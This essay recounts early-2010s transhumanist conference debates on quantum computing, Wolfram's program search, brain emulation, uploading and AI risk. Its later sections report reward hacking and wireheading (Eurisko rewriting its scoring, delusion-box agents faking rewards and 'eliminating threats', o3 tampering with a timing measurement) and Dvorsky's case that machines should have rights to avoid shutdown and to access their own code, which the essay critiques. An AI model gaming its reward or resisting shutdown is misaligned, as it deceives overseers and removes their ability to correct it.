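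Even some people at D-Wave were wary of the bigger promises. In *Quantum Computing*, a talk between the Harvard and Caltech summits, Gildert (2010) listed "Quantum computers are exponentially faster than classical computers!" as hype. Three years after the Harvard summit, Rose claimed that D-Wave had a machine "better at something than any other option available". Aaronson replied in *D-Wave* that the evidence did not support this.

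Rose never treated quantum hardware as enough to build a general intelligence. In *Building a Quantum Computer* (2013), he asked why no computer had written a bestseller and concluded that a thinking machine would take a lot of money and time. Money and time have since produced capable language models, but on conventional chips. Quantum machine learning is still an active research field, but it is not used to train the leading systems. D-Wave's most prominent result of 2025 was a simulation of magnetic materials.

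### Wolfram's search through all programs

Wolfram began with rule 30, a very simple program that computes each row of black and white cells from the previous row. For each cell, the program checks whether the left neighbour is black, and whether at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. If exactly one of these two conditions is true, the cell becomes black in the next row. Otherwise it becomes white. Starting from one black cell, this produces a pattern so irregular that Mathematica had used it to generate random numbers for 23 years.

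Wolfram drew his Principle of Computational Equivalence from many experiments of this kind. According to the principle, some programs do obviously simple things, but all programs above a low threshold perform equally sophisticated computations. The principle is a conjecture, though mathematicians have proved part of what it predicts by showing that certain tiny programs are universal, meaning that they can run any other program given the right input.

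Wolfram therefore argued that the weather is as sophisticated as a brain, and that saying it has a mind of its own is "not so silly after all". He had looked for a signal that would prove intelligence to a distant observer, but found that none of the candidates did. For example, when Marconi heard whooshing on his yacht's radio in the middle of the Atlantic, he first guessed that it came from Martians, but it came from physical processes in the upper atmosphere. Wolfram concluded that intelligence has no abstract definition. He said that it requires sophisticated computation, but that beyond this people use the word to mean something like themselves, with a shared history.

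Wolfram said that engineers usually build step by step and insist on foreseeing what each part will do, which rules out most programs, including many useful ones. His company instead listed trillions of simple programs and tested them for the properties it wanted, much as Edison had tested filaments. Several algorithms in Mathematica came from such searches. The most efficient algorithms often looked random, and he expected technology to become harder to understand as it improved.

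In Wolfram's view, computing power is plentiful, and the difficulty in AI is selecting the computations that people care about. His question-answering system, Wolfram|Alpha, solved physics problems with mathematics rather than by imitating human reasoning. He thought it would fail a Turing test because it had too much knowledge to pass for a human. It also had trouble with the "strange utterances" that people typed into it.

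Schulman, writing for The New Atlantis, objected that nobody can learn what intelligence is like from a space of possible programs. He asked how thinking about that space would help anyone write a program to do their taxes. His criticism slightly undervalues the search method, which had produced working algorithms, but it is a good objection to the claim about intelligence.

Systems with equal computational power can differ in their ability to reach goals. A laptop has the same computational power whether it runs a chess program that plays at random or one that beats every human. A storm might in principle be capable of any computation, but nobody can set its starting conditions so that it plays chess, and it wouldn't do so on its own.

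Salamon argued at the 2009 Singularity Summit that speed also matters, according to the rough transcript. A person with enough time could emulate any mind by following a computer program by hand, but this would be useless if one second of the mind's thought took eons. "Intelligence is about responding to events as they happen," she said. She illustrated the upper limit with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable pattern consistent with its data and requires far too much computation for any real computer to run.

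Hutter and Shane Legg had also published the kind of definition that Wolfram thought impossible. They defined an agent's intelligence as its average success at earning reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Wolfram could fairly object that someone has to decide what counts as a reward and how to measure simplicity. Unlike his principle, though, the definition distinguishes between the two chess programs.

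Wolfram's search method is also limited to short programs, because each extra bit of length doubles the work. Checking a trillion programs, or about 2⁴⁰, covers only those up to roughly 40 bits long. Wolfram answered that very short programs already behave in rich ways. Rich behaviour is common, though, and the particular behaviour an engineer wants may be very rare.

Modern networks are also the product of search, and people understand them poorly, as Wolfram predicted. But their developers start from one network and improve it in small steps, rather than listing programs and testing them. This is closer to the evolutionary search that Wolfram thought less original. The human-like qualities he expected to be hard to encode came largely from training on human writing, which also made computers good at interpreting strange utterances.

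### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is an attempt to build intelligence without first working out what intelligence is. Sandberg told the 2009 Singularity Summit that engineers might reproduce a brain's low-level parts, such as the ion channels in its cells, without understanding how they produce thought. According to an attendee, he said that a scan would need a resolution of at least 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres and that existing machines could do better. At that resolution, a scan of a 1.2-litre human brain would contain about 10²¹ points and, at one byte per point, fill a billion one-terabyte drives.

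Hayworth explained how to get such a scan. Soon after death, a technician floods the brain with glutaraldehyde to fix the proteins in place, and then with osmium tetroxide to stabilise the fats. The brain becomes a block of plastic that researchers can slice and photograph with an electron microscope. Hayworth was doing this with mouse brains. Asked whether a mind could be extracted from such a block, he answered "almost certainly yes", according to Reason, and he expected a map of every synapse in a human brain within ten years. The Chronicle Review later quoted him as saying humanity was "on a beeline to mind uploading".

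Koene worked on the next step, getting the scanned brain to run on a computer. Engineers need the brain's state at a given moment and the rules by which each state leads to the next. A map of the wiring supplies only part of this information.

PZ Myers, the biologist who had attacked Kurzweil's genome argument, doubted that a dead brain could supply the rest of the information. In *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), he drew on his work with zebrafish brains, which are a fraction of a millimetre across. He wrote that even with strong chemicals and such tiny specimens, fixing the tissue did not accurately preserve its living state. Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* gives his doubts some support. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later nobody could derive all its behaviour from the diagram, partly because the diagram does not show how strongly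 each connection acts.

More recent work gives Hayworth more support. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and a simple simulation based on that wiring correctly predicted which neurons take part in tasting and feeding. In 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 500 million synapses. A human brain is about a million times larger than that, so his ten-year forecast was badly wrong.

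Brain preservation has advanced further than brain mapping. At Harvard, John Smart announced a prize for keeping every synaptic connection in a brain intact, and The New Atlantis reported that his foundation had secured $100,000 to fund it. Hayworth said in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that he had started the prize as a challenge to Alcor, a cryonics company. A team from 21st Century Medicine won it with a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, using chemical fixation and very cold storage. The judges assessed the brains' visible structure. Nobody has revived or emulated a mind from a brain preserved in this way.

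### Whether a copy is the same person

Hopkins told the Harvard audience that he would love to be uploaded but that it wouldn't work. As Scarlato noted, he began with the language of advocates, who speak of a mind that is "in" a brain and that a machine could "transfer" to a computer, as if it were an object. That makes sense for a soul, he argued, but most transhumanists are materialists. If a mind is a pattern, it is a way of arranging matter, and a computer can only arrange other matter in a similar way, which produces a copy with a different history.

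He supported this with a thought experiment, which The New Atlantis described. A gunman says he will shoot you, but will first copy your mind into the next room. You might hope to fall asleep here and wake up there. Then the gunman says he has made the copy but was joking about the shooting. The person next door is now plainly somebody else, and since nothing about that person has changed, the copy wasn't you a moment earlier either.

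Some defenders of uploading answered that brains replace their own matter all the time. One reader of the post compared uploading to getting two prosthetic arms, and said it makes no difference whether the operations happen together or a week apart. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who had made an argument like Hopkins's in 2003, replied that natural replacement is gradual. But when asked whether consciousness would stop if the replacement went faster than some limit, he said there was no such limit. That makes it hard to argue against uploading only because the matter is new.

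Another reply is to upload gradually. The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined a surgeon who replaces a brain a few neurons at a time with simulated ones, while the patient stays awake and notices nothing. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguished this from scanning a whole brain and loading the result into a computer. Zimmer (2010), in *Can You Live Forever?*, reported that Chalmers favoured going "neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout". Gubrud was not persuaded, because a person killed instantly by a bomb wouldn't notice anything either.

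Hayworth did not think consciousness had to be continuous. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) opens with a patient who needs risky surgery for an aneurysm deep in the brain. Surgeons sometimes cool such patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and those who recover are still themselves. This shows that a person can survive a pause in brain activity, though these patients keep the same brain throughout.

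The gunman case establishes that a copy and a surviving original are two people, and two people cannot both be identical to one earlier person. It is a weaker argument against gradual replacement, which leaves no original behind. It is also compatible with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories and character, even without strict identity. No experiment seems able to settle whether a person survives uploading, because an accurate upload would report having survived either way.

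The dispute makes little difference to building a general intelligence. Schulman pointed out in The New Atlantis that Hopkins's argument assumes the copy would be conscious and closely resemble the original, so it does not address how to build one. It also does not settle what people would owe such a copy, or whether they could punish it for a crime it remembers but did not commit.

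## What speakers said about AI's goals, dangers and rights

Listeners heckled Goertzel at the end of the first day at Harvard, according to The New Atlantis. He had just described a "global brain" and AIs far more intelligent than humans, and had called the prospect scary but not bad. A listener shouted, "Unless they decide to wipe us like parasites!" Goertzel replied that people would still be part of these AIs. Another listener called out, "What you mean 'we,' human?", adapting an old joke in which the Lone Ranger says "we" are in trouble and his companion Tonto objects to being included.

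Goertzel's answer relied on people merging with AI. Earlier in the talk he had predicted one big network with people plugged into it, and a superintelligence that grew out of such a network would include human beings. That October, in a blog post that IEET carried, he wrote that he wanted to become a "transhuman superbeing". He wanted everyone else to have the same chance, without anyone being forced, and he hoped that ordinary humans would continue to exist if some preferred to stay that way. He also thought an AGI would learn human values best by interacting with people, because much of what people value takes the form of habit and sympathy and is hard to write down.

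This doesn't really answer the heckler. A network can contain people without depending on them, and anyone who declined to join would still need protection from it.

In the same post, Goertzel agreed with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, and added that nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI could too. He disagreed with the Singularity Institute about how likely that was.

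### The Singularity Institute's argument

Salamon argued at the 2009 Singularity Summit that intelligence can transform the world and that an intelligence explosion may be sudden. She said an uncontrolled explosion would kill everybody, while a controlled one could save them.

The suddenness comes from Good's feedback loop, which might take an AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone could intervene.

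The Institute held that intelligence is a capacity for reaching goals and does not determine which goals an agent has. In its view, engineers could in principle build a vast range of minds, and only a small part of that range would care about human beings. Yudkowsky had argued in a 2008 book chapter that an AI could kill people without hating them if it had other goals and a use for the atoms in their bodies.

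Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to argue that an AI might not correct bad goals as it grew wiser. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2013) quotes it. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so if he understands what the pill does, he refuses it. A rational AI would likewise judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, and would usually reject the change. An error in the original goals would then survive every later improvement.

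Such errors are easy to make. Yampolskiy gives the example of ordering a machine to "make all people happy". The machine could obey by giving everyone a daily cocktail of drugs, or by surgically fixing a smile on every face. It could also kill everyone, since no unhappy people would then remain. Human listeners rule these out without noticing, because they share common sense that the order leaves unstated.

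The Institute concluded that an intelligence explosion would cause harm by default and that designers must get the AI's goals right before one begins. The Gandhi argument also gives some reason for optimism, because if goals are that stable, good ones would last too.

### Goertzel's rebuttal

Goertzel wrote his October 2010 post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", after the Institute's sympathisers had filled the comments under an earlier post about OpenCog. One of them told him that going ahead without being completely certain it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust.

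Goertzel had close ties to the Institute. It and his company Novamente had jointly provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008, and for a while he held the title of the Institute's Director of Research. The relationship weakened after Vassar took over as the Institute's leader, but he and Goertzel worked together on the board of Humanity+, which Goertzel chaired. Both were on the programme at Caltech five weeks after the post.

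Goertzel used the term "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He said he had never found a clear written argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises and answered each.

| Premise, as Goertzel reconstructed it | His answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans | Plausible, but great intelligence may bring a sense of connection with other beings |
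| Human value is complex and fragile, so a roughly human value system would soon drift into something hostile | Human value has changed constantly and taken many forms, so it is fairly robust |
| A "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast intelligence explosion, is fairly likely at some level of ability | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has plainly shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and the path there should be gradual |
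| A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without proven safety will probably end badly for people | Nobody can yet estimate this, and experiments with early AGIs will show what it depends on |

Goertzel doubted that anyone could supply the proof the Institute wanted. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which physicists revise. It also needs a precise definition of "friendly", which nobody has. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

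His alternative was to build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot maids, and to study their ethics along with their abilities. People could then use a tested theory to decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies. He worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about a takeoff. He also saw harm in delay, since many people die each day of conditions that an AGI might help cure.

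Goertzel was right that showing a disaster to be possible does not show it to be likely, and that the Institute had not set out its case carefully enough. His answer on fragile values is weaker. He said that human values have varied through history, but that doesn't bear much on the claim that a powerful optimiser working from an incomplete list of values could produce something terrible, as with the smiles. He recommended proceeding partly because he thought nobody would stop anyway, but he admitted to having no strong sense of the odds that a takeoff would go well, which makes his recommendation uncomfortable.

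He also noted that informed futurists such as Bostrom, Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson rejected the Scary Idea. But five years later, Goertzel (2015) replied in *Superintelligence* to Bostrom's book of the same name, which argued that advanced AI might be a major threat to human existence and needed heavy regulation.

### Would a superintelligence need people?

Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site close to the Institute, discussed the post in a long thread, *Ben Goertzel* (2010). Much of the thread was about the heckler's question at Harvard. One commenter held that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an agent without it misses the gains from endless cooperation. Another asked how much empathy the commenter had for an *E. coli* bacterium. The commenter answered that they had none, because nobody can cooperate with a bacterium. The critics thought a superintelligence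 might lack empathy for people for the same reason.

A more careful defence of cooperation used the economic law of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design ten machines or write a hundred reports, while a person can design one machine or write fifty reports. For each report it writes, the AI gives up a tenth of a machine, while the person gives up only a fiftieth. The AI therefore does better to design machines and buy its reports from the person.

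According to the replies, this argument makes two assumptions. The first is that trading takes little time or other resources, but a very fast AI might lose more by waiting for a human answer than by writing the report itself. The second is that the AI has no better use for its trading partner. Human traders can usually only trade with a less productive neighbour or ignore them, but an AI might use the neighbour's matter and energy to build something more productive. These replies also apply to Goertzel's merger, because an AI that could replace its human parts with better ones would have no practical reason to keep them.

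Another commenter thought the danger was already visible in human institutions. Political parties chase campaign funds and companies chase money at the expense of what they are supposed to provide, and people have not managed to stop them. The commenter doubted that people would do better against something smarter.

The two sides were transhumanists who disagreed about method and odds, and neither persuaded the other. In January 2012 the Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, opened a written debate with Goertzel, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), by listing beliefs they shared. Both thought that involuntary death is bad and avoidable, that people can improve themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity is on a risky course.

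### Gildert's talk and the problem of wireheading

At Caltech, Gildert gave a talk called "Pavlov's AI: What do superintelligences REALLY want?" The schedule from ASIM, a group that promoted uploading, links to a video. Gildert explained the talk in a January 2011 blog post, "Pavlov's AI – What did it mean?" Yampolskiy cites the post when he writes that artificial reward learners are as likely as people to take shortcuts to their rewards, so the talk was probably about wireheading.

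An agent is wireheading when it triggers its own reward signal directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put a wire into the reward centre of a rat's brain and gave the rat a lever that sent a current through the wire. The rat pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and lost interest in food and water.

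Yampolskiy reports a simple machine example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A chess program keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, playing is a poor strategy, because a game adds one at most, while a single edit to the memory could add a million. If its goal is instead to win games, and its model of the world represents games and winning correctly, it predicts that editing the counter would not win it any more games, so it leaves the counter alone.

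Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s, had already done something similar. It could rewrite its own rules for making discoveries. Lenat would leave it running overnight and sometimes find it idle in the morning, because it had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and doing nothing produces no errors. Another of its rules searched for successful rules and listed itself as having helped propose them, which earned it a very high rating. Lenat responded by putting the scoring code where Eurisko could not change it.

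In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of ideal agent would cheat if they could. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its observations before receiving them. An agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1 receives its reward as one of these observations, so it can set the reward to 1 permanently.

Let p be the agent's confidence that the box exists and r its average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most

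p × r + (1 − p) × 1

where the last term generously assumes perfect reward if there is no box. The first value exceeds the second once p > 1/(2 − r). A cleaning robot that averages 0.6 for honest work would therefore start to cheat, at the latest, when it was about 71% sure that the box was real. One that averages 0.9 might hold out until 91%.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about two other agents. An agent with a fixed goal would fake the observations that count as success, and an agent whose goal is to predict its observations would feed itself predictable ones. The knowledge-seeking agent was the only one that would not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. Hibbard (2011) cautioned in *Model-based Utility Functions* that these arguments, although written in a formal style, are not complete proofs.

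A wireheaded machine might be dangerous as well as useless. Ring and Orseau also considered agents that can lose their own code. In a simplified case, the best reward learner behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because its perfect reward continues as long as its program stays intact. They suggested that an agent with a fixed goal might look for a safe place to use the box, and could protect itself by hiding, negotiating or "eliminating threats". People able to switch it off would be an obvious threat, so wireheading raises the same worry as the Institute's argument, though for different reasons.

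Hibbard's solution resembled the honest chess program: define an agent's goals in terms of its model of the external world, so that it gains nothing by fooling its own senses. Yampolskiy reported that most researchers in the area expected sufficiently advanced machines to avoid wireheading for this reason, but he still judged the problem unsolved. He argued that even an agent that judged changes to its own goals correctly 99% of the time would make many mistakes, because a superintelligence makes trillions of decisions a second. This overstates the risk, because very few of those decisions would be about changing its goals, and it could check the important ones repeatedly. His stronger point was that nobody knew how to tie a goal to the real world rather than to a measurement of it.

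The chess counter was a thought experiment, but developers of language models now struggle with the same problem, which they call "reward hacking". In an ordinary test in 2025, the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's commercial model o3 to make a program run faster, and o3 tampered with the software that measured the time.

### Dvorsky's case for machine rights

On the second morning at Harvard, Dvorsky turned from the dangers of AI to how people might treat machines. According to Scarlato, he complained that ethical considerations had been missing throughout the conference. Schulman's impression of the first day gives this complaint some support, since he thought Goertzel's closing remark was the first time anyone had used the word "ethics".

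Dvorsky wanted the law to recognise the rights of conscious machines before any existed, because bad precedents are hard to undo. He gave the example of animal rights campaigners, who have to work against thousands of years of custom. His argument covered only machines with subjective awareness, which he took to imply moral worth, and not ordinary robots or computers.

He blamed the neglect of the subject partly on vitalism, the belief that life depends on a non-physical ingredient, and partly on "substrate chauvinism", the prejudice that only a biological being can deserve rights. He rejected the Turing test as a way of deciding the matter because it measures only behaviour, and a machine could pass it without being conscious. He preferred functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system. Neuroscientists would map the "organs of conscious function" in the brain,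 and a machine with the same functions would count as having the same experiences.

Dvorsky proposed that a machine that met the criteria for personhood should receive basic rights, including the rights not to be shut down and to access its own source code. He asked that, until then, citizen scientists support neuroscience, promote the personhood of other animals, and oppose patents on life.

The test relies on functionalism, which Dvorsky assumed. Functionalism may be right, but someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue would not accept a functional match as evidence. Even a functionalist would need to know which functions matter, and nobody knew. Yampolskiy, writing three years later, knew of no approach that would make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense.

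The two rights, to access its own code and not to be switched off, would remove the main safeguards that people worried about AI's goals had in mind. A machine with access to its own code could rewrite its goals or its reward, which Lenat had prevented Eurisko from doing. If nobody were allowed to switch the machine off, its designers would have to get its goals right the first time. A conscious machine might still have moral worth, but anyone who grants it these rights needs to have solved much of the Institute's problem already.

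Hughes had proposed a more cautious scheme in 2007, in conference remarks that IEET published. It would let machine minds own property and vote if they could understand and obey the obligations of a democracy. A mind would need a licence for any ability as dangerous as a weapon or a motor vehicle, and accountable governments would control anything equivalent to a bomb. Hughes based civil rights on what a mind can understand and do, which is easier to test than whether it feels anything.

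Dvorsky had asked his audience to help prepare a campaign for mach
rights, and AI companies now argue about a version of his question. In 2025 Anthropic began a research programme on the possible welfare of its models and let some of them end abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that year that companies should not build machines that even seem conscious, because people would start to campaign for the machines' rights.

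### Danger on the programmes

After Dvorsky spoke at Harvard, more speakers there discussed ethics. Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics research group, discussed military robots and what might happen when enhanced soldiers return to civilian life. The entrepreneur Tony Greenberg proposed a "singularity bill of rights" for humans and machines, along with a stock exchange that would rate companies against it. None of the fifteen speakers listed that morning gave a talk on whether a superintelligence might kill people, and the subject came up at the summit mainly because someone shouted it out.

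The Caltech schedule has 26 slots, 19 of them with titles. Two titles, Gildert's and Goertzel's "Building Better Minds", directly concern an AI's goals. Goertzel's promised a path to "beneficial" AGI. No title mentions risk, though Vassar's talk on the "Vingean Singularity" may also have touched on danger.

The Singularity Summits did not give the subject a much larger share of their talks than the Humanity+ summits did. In 2009 Yudkowsky and Salamon were two of about 25 speakers, and most of the others talked about how to build AI, how to copy brains or where technology was heading. Both series had to fill two days for a paying public. They differed more clearly in what speakers argued. Salamon told the audience that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would be fatal, while Goertzel told his that they would be part of the explosion.

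More detailed work on AI's dangers appeared at research conferences. The 2011 AGI conference in Mountain View, California, included Ring and Orseau's paper and one by Yudkowsky on complex values. Arel, who had promoted reward-driven learning at Harvard the year before, contributed an abstract on the risk that such learning would produce an adversarial AGI. In December 2012 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored a conference that Omohundro's site, Self-Aware Systems, calls the first on the impacts and risks of AGI. Omohundro was a keynote speaker. Humanity+ met in San Francisco the same month, and Goertzel spoke there about what will come after language.
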